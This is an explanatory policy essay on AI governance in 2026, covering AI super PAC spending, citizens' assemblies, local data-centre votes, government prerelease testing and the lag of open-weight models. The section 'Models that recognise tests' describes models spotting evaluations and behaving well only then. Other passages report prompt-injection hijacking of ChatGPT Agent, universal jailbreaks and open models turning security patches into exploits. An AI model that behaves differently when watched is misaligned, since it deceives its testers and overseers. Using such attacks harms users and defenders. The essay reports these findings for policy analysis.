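The dispute also reached the election campaign through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and one national rulebook. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that its other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Brockman helped fund this campaign against state rules before he co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent money on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

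The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Leading the Future network had entered only one competitive general-election race, the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

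The 2026 midterm results are weak evidence that organised money cannot win votes. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But about two-thirds of that money came from the crypto industry, and an unpopular Republican party was losing nearly everywhere. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures, whereas Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives anger about data centres more of the credit for Democratic victories.

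Political spending may also influence politicians more than voters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the crypto network Fairshake spreads small sums across safe seats to reward loyalty and improve its win rate. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Members of Congress who would have won anyway may still be grateful for the help, or worry about being targeted as Bores was.

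Voters also cannot judge influence that is hidden from them. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

After the election, Hashim expected Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress should instead write a light-touch law, because the president prefers that approach and could veto a stricter bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

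### Citizens' assemblies and a developer's consultation

Citizens' assemblies on AI have had much less power than voters. In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government invited 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in Europe over three weekends. They broadly welcomed the technology but wanted people to stay in control of it. The panel could only advise, and it reported after EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, so its members could influence how officials applied the law but not its contents.

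A citizens' assembly can matter more if a decision follows it. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. They recommended removing the ban, a parliamentary committee examined their proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove it in a referendum. No government has connected an assembly on frontier AI to a binding vote in this way.

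AI developers have also sought public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with wide support, and turned them into principles. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, though the public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

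Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The experiment suggests that ordinary people can write usable rules for a model. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

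In Bovens's terms, this was consultation, because participants could not impose any consequence if Anthropic ignored them. The company also set the question, asking how a chatbot should behave but not whether to build a more powerful one.

People can learn about AI, which weakens the usual objection that most of them know too little about it to be given more power. In a 2019 American experiment called America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues with the help of briefing papers and experts. Compared with a control group's, their opinions changed a lot and mostly converged. Voters also don't need to understand how a model works to decide how much risk they would accept. A harder problem is that only the participants learn anything, while millions of other voters keep their old opinions. Whoever writes the briefing papers can also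 influence the outcome, so an assembly on superintelligence would need papers that both Amodei and his critics considered fair.

### Local votes on data centres

When voters had real power over AI in 2026, they used it on data centres. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes communities turning to ballot measures as an alternative. Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first such referendum in April. About two-thirds of its voters chose to require public approval for large tax-financing districts, which cities can use to support data centres. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% to ban data centres, blocking at least one that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*.

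On 3 November voters decided 41 local measures and favoured limits on data centre development in 40 of them. The table groups the results that Bonatesta (2026) lists in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| What voters did | Measures | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | Yes |
| Banned some, usually large ones | 12 | Yes, unless a court intervenes |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Yes |
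| Required zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Yes |
| Rejected proposals that would have helped projects | 6 | Yes |
| Opposed data centres in an advisory vote | 9 | No |
| Rejected an extra review for new developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Yes |

Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. These are ordinary local concerns, so the voting results are poor evidence that people share the precautionary fear of losing control of AI. Local officials often wanted the projects for ordinary reasons too. Port Washington's mayor, Ted Neitzke, said he lay awake thinking about having no development and what that would do to the schools and roads (Michigan Public, *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that*, 2026).

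Winning a local vote against data centres did not always stop construction. In Trenton, Ohio, the city council held a vote only after the state's Supreme Court ordered it to. About 80% of voters then approved a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. The property developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, and it sued the city nine days after the election. It argues that the ban cannot cancel earlier approvals on which it has spent more than $42 million (Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Construction continued. The city promised to defend the ban, but residents asked to join the case because they believed the city and Prologis "share a common goal" (Nissley (2026), in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*).

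Prologis's argument is reasonable, because few companies would build anything if each election could cancel their permits, and courts exist partly to protect people from majorities. Other courts have intervened even earlier. In Emporia, Kansas, a judge ordered a vote on a ban but suspended the ban's legal effect whatever the result (Bot Mutiny's *Data Center Bans Go to Voters in 3 Towns Before Nov 3*, 2026). In Frederick County, Maryland, a judge ruled that voters could not decide on a data-centre zone because the county's charter does not allow referendums on that kind of ordinance (Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

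Together, local decisions could still affect frontier AI. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on data-centre construction. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned American data-centre expansion. If that happened, votes about noise and electricity bills might slow AI more than Anthropic's 14-day wait does, though developers would move some of the capacity elsewhere.

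### Whether voters may choose more risk

The public might also choose to develop AI faster than precautionary experts think is safe. If decisions about values belong to citizens, this one seems to as well. People accept risks when they climb mountains or vote for nuclear power, and a scientist who overruled them for their own good would be one of Dahl's guardians. Voters already weigh most of the kinds of risk that AI poses, such as more fraud or lost jobs, and they can change their minds if the results are bad.

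The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. A majority can consent only for its own community, and a model that escaped human control in Texas could kill people in Kenya who never had a vote. Majority rule is also easier to accept because the losing side can win a later election, but human extinction would mean no later elections. Even a unanimous country would therefore have doubtful authority to risk extinction.

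Supporters of faster development can reply that patients who die during a delay never consented to it either. No policy has everyone's consent, so the objection alone cannot settle the choice between speed and caution. It is still a reason to prefer policies that leave later voters more options, which usually means a delay with a fixed end that they can renew or cancel.

The Superintelligence Statement is stricter because it requires both scientific consensus and public support. Under that rule, neither voters nor scientists could accept a danger on everyone's behalf without the other group's agreement.

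## Government testing of frontier models

Voters and legislators can decide how much risk to accept, but someone then has to find out how risky a particular model is. Advocates of the capacity-based orientation argue that a rule is only as useful as a government's ability to apply it, so governments should build testing, expert staff, reporting channels and emergency plans before they take on legal powers, or at least at the same time.

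A case from medicine shows what this involves. In September 1960 an American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the pharmacologist who reviewed the application, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company withdrew its application, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

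Kelsey could do this because she knew what good evidence looked like, the company had to give her its data, and the law let her refuse approval. The United States and Britain have people who can test frontier models but cannot keep them off the market. The European Union has that legal power, but probably fewer people who can run the tests.

### How a prerelease test works

Government testers usually get a few days or weeks with a model, over a secure connection to the developer's servers. The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing these versions shows what a criminal could do with the model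 after getting past its safeguards or stealing its weights.

Testers then choose a danger, such as help with making a chemical weapon, and break it into tasks that they can score. Some are written questions that human experts have also answered. Others take place on an isolated computer network, where the model has to break in or complete a long job by itself. Testers give the model tools and try many prompts, because a lazy test makes a model look safer than it is. If a model has a probability p of completing a task on one try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is

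1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds at a task on 5% of tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Testers who try twice will probably see it fail both times, but an attacker can keep trying.

Finally, the testers attack the version the public will get and tell the developer what they found. In July 2025 CAISI staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for operating a user's computer. By combining the flaws with a trick that made the agent obey an attacker, the staff could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, although no law required it to.

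### Models that recognise tests

A test of how a model tends to behave is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

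A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and their test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test four times out of five and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 18% of dangerous models, and after a pass the chance is still

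(0.1 × 0.82) ÷ (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8.4%.

The testers have done the same work and learned almost nothing.

Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognizes that it is being tested, unless it deliberately does badly. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or examine the model's internal workings. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Such a check requires much deeper access than a connection to the company's servers, so an agency that wants reliable evidence has to ask for more access than most companies now give.

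### CAISI and the June order

| Body | Staff | Budget | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Probably a few dozen | $10 million to $15 million a year | Voluntary agreements | None |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | More than 125, only some of them on frontier models | €46.5 million when it opened | Can demand it | Can have a model withdrawn and fine its developer |

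The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

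Four weeks later President Trump signed an executive order that put other agencies in charge. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It required them only to consult the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

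According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI". The order does not include the FDA's power to withhold approval, since it rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Its benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. Even so, some opponents feared that the order would lead to mandatory reviews and count against companies that did not take part.

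The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies had discussed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, complained of "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them and foreign governments would learn what Washington can detect. It is harder to see why the public should not know which models qualify or what happens when one does badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise asks for verifiable evidence in place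 of "institutional faith".

In April the White House removed its chosen head of CAISI, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took a section about the new agreements off its website without explanation. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had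 no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

CAISI is also short of money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) reports that Congress last gave NIST $1.85 billion, of which CAISI received $10 million. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do what the AI Action Plan asks of it. Pay is another problem, because most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 and AI companies offer engineers several times that.

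In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). FedScoop reported that he proposed raising its funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. Other proposals would give it new powers.

### Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office

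Transformer estimates that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily. They have some reason to, since it can find problems that their own staff miss, and a good result carries more weight from a government than from a company.

The institute has published results from more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that staff found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But the time experts needed to find one that worked on dangerous biology questions rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Governments can conclude that safeguards are worth demanding because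 they slow attackers down, but that no one should rely on them alone.

The European Union wrote its AI Act before it hired people to test models. The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. They do not need the Office's approval to release a model.

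Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could owe €1.5 billion, roughly 30 times the EU AI Office's initial budget.

The Office's most useful product so far is a code of practice from July 2025 that explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that accept the safety chapter send the Office a written safety report on each new frontier model and have five days to report a theft of model weights. The Office has needed outside expertise to check these reports, and in 2025 it offered contracts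 worth about €9 million for help testing models for weapons risks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but not the duties for frontier models. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028.

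### Readiness in 24 countries

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared the progress of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. For each country, researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents and whether any authority has suspended a system. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest). S and A mean "relatively stable arrangements". A country reached a tier by meeting its conditions rather than by accumulating points, and adopting a rule did not count as proof that anyone had applied it.

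| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating technical standards | About two-thirds |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
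| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting what deployed systems may do | About a fifth |

The results from the 24 countries support the capacity argument fairly well. Countries do best on things that officials can write down, and worst on those that need engineers, practice and someone on call.

The method has some bias, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A government that tests models in secret will look less prepared than it is, and the unpublished American framework could not be counted. France, Germany and Italy also get credit for EU rules that apply directly to them, even if EU institutions do the work. The lowest income group contained only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to say much about poorer countries.

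### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments will never be able to inspect a frontier company. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, Ethiopia's regulator cannot inspect the laboratory that trained it, and a threat to ban the product may not worry a company that earns little there.

Such countries can still usefully test how a model behaves in their own languages and in the hospitals, banks and ministries that buy it. In 2025 government testers from several countries, including Kenya, tried two models in ten languages, among them Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. An American or British agency working alone would probably have missed this, and the developers could use the result too.

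Testing takes far less compute than training but still needs some, and Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. Skilled evaluators are even scarcer, and a government that trains one may lose her to a company abroad within a year. Qiao and colleagues propose cheap public tools, materials in local languages, regional training and long-term technical support. They would judge the help by whether people still use and maintain the tools. This is a good test because a donated system soon becomes useless if nobody can update it. Neighbouring countries could also share one testing body and bargain with companies together, as the EU's members do.

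### Private checkers

Governments that cannot hire enough experts could delegate the checking. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers would join voluntarily and, once certified, could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, when customers misused their models. Dean Ball later worked in the White House on the AI Action Plan.

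He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which testing method works best. Several private bodies could try different ones and compete. They would examine a whole company instead of one model at a time, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a legal definition of "frontier model" soon goes out of date. A private body could also pay market salaries.

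The weakness is that developers would choose their own examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the grade. The agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities that later failed. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, and a government could withdraw a careless certifier's authorisation. But spotting carelessness would take some of the same experts the government could not hire, though fewer of them, since auditing three certifiers is less work than testing every model.

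The legal protection also makes it harder for victims to recover their losses. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or penniless. Ball's proposal makes most sense if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits would, but nobody has tried it on frontier AI. Some states have chosen to require outside audits without offering immunity in exchange.

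### Preparing society instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put more of the effort into resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model the attacker has, and into incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. An email that a criminal uses for fraud may read exactly like a marketing message, so the recipient's spam filter is a better place to stop it. They also argue that limits on who may have a technology must work on every developer, including foreign ones, and leave everyone exposed after the first failure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) divides resilience measures into ways to avoid a harmful use, defend against it and repair the damage.

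The June order includes some measures that would be useful even if every prerelease test missed a danger. It created a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find software flaws and decide which to patch first, and it directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools.

But resilience depends on having time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, because institutions take years to adopt a technology even after it works. Attackers may not have to wait for institutions to change, though, and the partners who received Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than they could repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that slow repairs are a reason to spend more on repairs. Their approach suits fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, where defenders can learn from many small losses. It is less suited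 to an engineered pandemic and offers little against a system that people can no longer control. For those dangers, a government still wants to know what a model can do before it is released.

### Delay and dependence

Precautionary critics suspect that "build capacity first" means "regulate later". The European Commission gave them an example when it justified postponing the EU's high-risk rules partly by saying that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that dislike a rule can slow work on the standards and then cite the delay. But enforcing the rules without standards would have left small firms guessing how to comply.

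Setting a fixed date for enforcement deals with much of this. The EU's duties for frontier models began in August 2025 and its power to enforce them began a year later, which gave the AI Office a deadline for hiring. Legal powers can also create capacity, because a legislature finds it harder to leave an agency without staff after giving it a duty. CAISI shows the risk of building capacity before granting legal powers. It had skilled testers, 40 completed evaluations and agreements with five leading developers, but officials could still stop its reports with an instruction.

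The other objection is that an agency comes to depend on the companies it tests. A developer that dislikes a report can end a voluntary agreement, and many people who know how to test frontier models used to work for a developer or hope to work for one. Even the tests may come from industry. DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, was the first to come out of a partnership between CAISI and Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

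Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent for his outside evaluators, suggests that the worry about independence is serious. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too readily to the banks and were afraid to speak up. The British institute's record is more encouraging, since it kept reporting broken safeguards in the products of companies that can refuse it access. But finding that a company should not release a model at all would be a harder test of the institute's independence, because companies can tolerate news of a jailbreak.

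A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, removes the threat that a company will withdraw from testing, but it doesn't protect the testers from political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which could let political staff see a bad result first and decide what happens to it. CAISI's director has no protection like that of the Federal Reserve's governors, who serve 14-year terms so that a president cannot easily replace them over an unwelcome decision.

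## Open-weight models and broad access

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai, without needing anyone's permission, whereas it needs a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release. It published its findings in July and September, although officials had told it in June to pause public reports on its model reviews. Advocates of the open orientation want everyone to have access to powerful models without needing permission. Opponents point out that this would give criminals access too.

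### Four arguments for releasing weights

People want open models for different reasons, and someone can accept one reason without accepting the others. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, counts investors, scientists, opponents of concentrated power and believers in software freedom among the supporters.

The commercial argument for open weights is that they lower prices. If the licence allows it, any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one run of a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5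 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far. But low prices don't cover the cost of training the next model. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise money because they give their weights away. This is probably why the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3.

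Scientists want a model's weights so they can examine its internal workings, alter it, and run exactly the same version years later. The developer of a closed model can change or retire it during a study. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that open-weight models accounted for 59.3% of model uses in research papers that worked with several model families. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers can therefore study such a model's behavior more easily than they can trace it to the training data.

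Privacy and national independence both depend on running the model on one's own machines. A hospital can then keep patient records in the building, and a government can keep using a model that a foreign government dislikes. Continued access became a practical concern in June, when Washington's directive led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. Such an order could not have switched off a copy of GLM on a server in Nairobi. But the server still needs imported chips and people who can maintain it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

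The last argument for open models is about power. If a few companies control the most capable systems, they can decide who gets them and on what terms, and governments can put pressure on those companies. An open alternative limits what any of them can demand, but less than enthusiasts hope, because running a model at scale still takes a data centre. If much of AI's power comes from running millions of copies at once, whoever owns the chips keeps most of that power. The supply of open models also depends on a handful of companies that can afford to train them and may stop giving them away.

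### Why nobody can undo a release

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and has staff who watch for abuse and ban accounts. The filters and the staff work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, so people who download the model get it too, but further training can often remove it easily. A developer that discovers a problem after releasing the weights can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

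Recent open models have offered little resistance to misuse even without such changes. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have found similar weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. AISI also met hardly any refusals when it tested open models on hacking.

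A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting models resisted a good deal of later training on such text, with little loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information included in their input, however. The method looks less promising for preventing hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing good software.

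### How far open models trail

The time lag between closed and open models determines how long a dangerous capability stays behind a company's safeguards. Researchers usually measure it by taking the best open model and finding when a closed model first performed as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

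AISI tested only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and then longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a February model on the short tasks but only a November 2025 model on the long ones. AISI had fewer long exercises and treats them as weaker evidence. On a separate index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 scored about the same as closed models from half a year earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a figure for general ability, averaged over the first months of 2026.

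| Estimate | Open model | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

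The two general estimates are closer than they look. Raschka's gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If the gap is L days at each release and T days pass between releases, the average is

L + T/2.

With L = 64 and T = 100 (roughly the number of days between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro), the average is 114 days, or nearly four months.

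Some of the benchmarks may overstate open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its setup to them. All these figures also exclude models that companies keep internal, so the gap to the best existing model is larger.

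AISI's newest result suggests that open-weight models are about five months behind closed ones in hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the Kimi model, whose weights were released in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with better defences. So the gap has stayed about the same since July, while the hacking skill that anyone can download has risen considerably.

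### What a gap of several months means for defenders

Suppose a closed model shows a new ability to find software flaws, and its developer gives defenders early access. They find N serious flaws, start repairing them after d months, and repair r each month. If an equally skilled open model arrives after G months, the number of flaws still open to attack is

N − r × (G − d).

If defenders have 10,000 flaws to repair, start after one month and repair 1,500 a month, a four-month gap would leave 5,500 flaws unrepaired and a seven-month gap would leave 1,000. With a ten-month gap, the top of the range that AISI measured for 2025, they would finish with time to spare.

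Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had written that models with similar abilities had arrived, so the defenders' head start lasted perhaps four or five months.

The formula is too favorable to defenders in one respect, because a fix protects nobody until users install it. Programmers often publish a fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can use it to locate the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who waits for fixes doesn't need a model that can find new flaws by itself.

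Open release also helps defenders whom Anthropic did not select, as it did Hugging Face, though they need someone who knows how to use the model. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations in 2026 to prepare for faster attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep these skills from criminals. That makes stronger defences more urgent, but the timing of a release can still matter. In the example above, each extra month before release lets defenders repair another 1,500 flaws.

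### Whether marginal risk is still low

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for such arguments in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted anyone who warned about open models to compare the world with a release to the world without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

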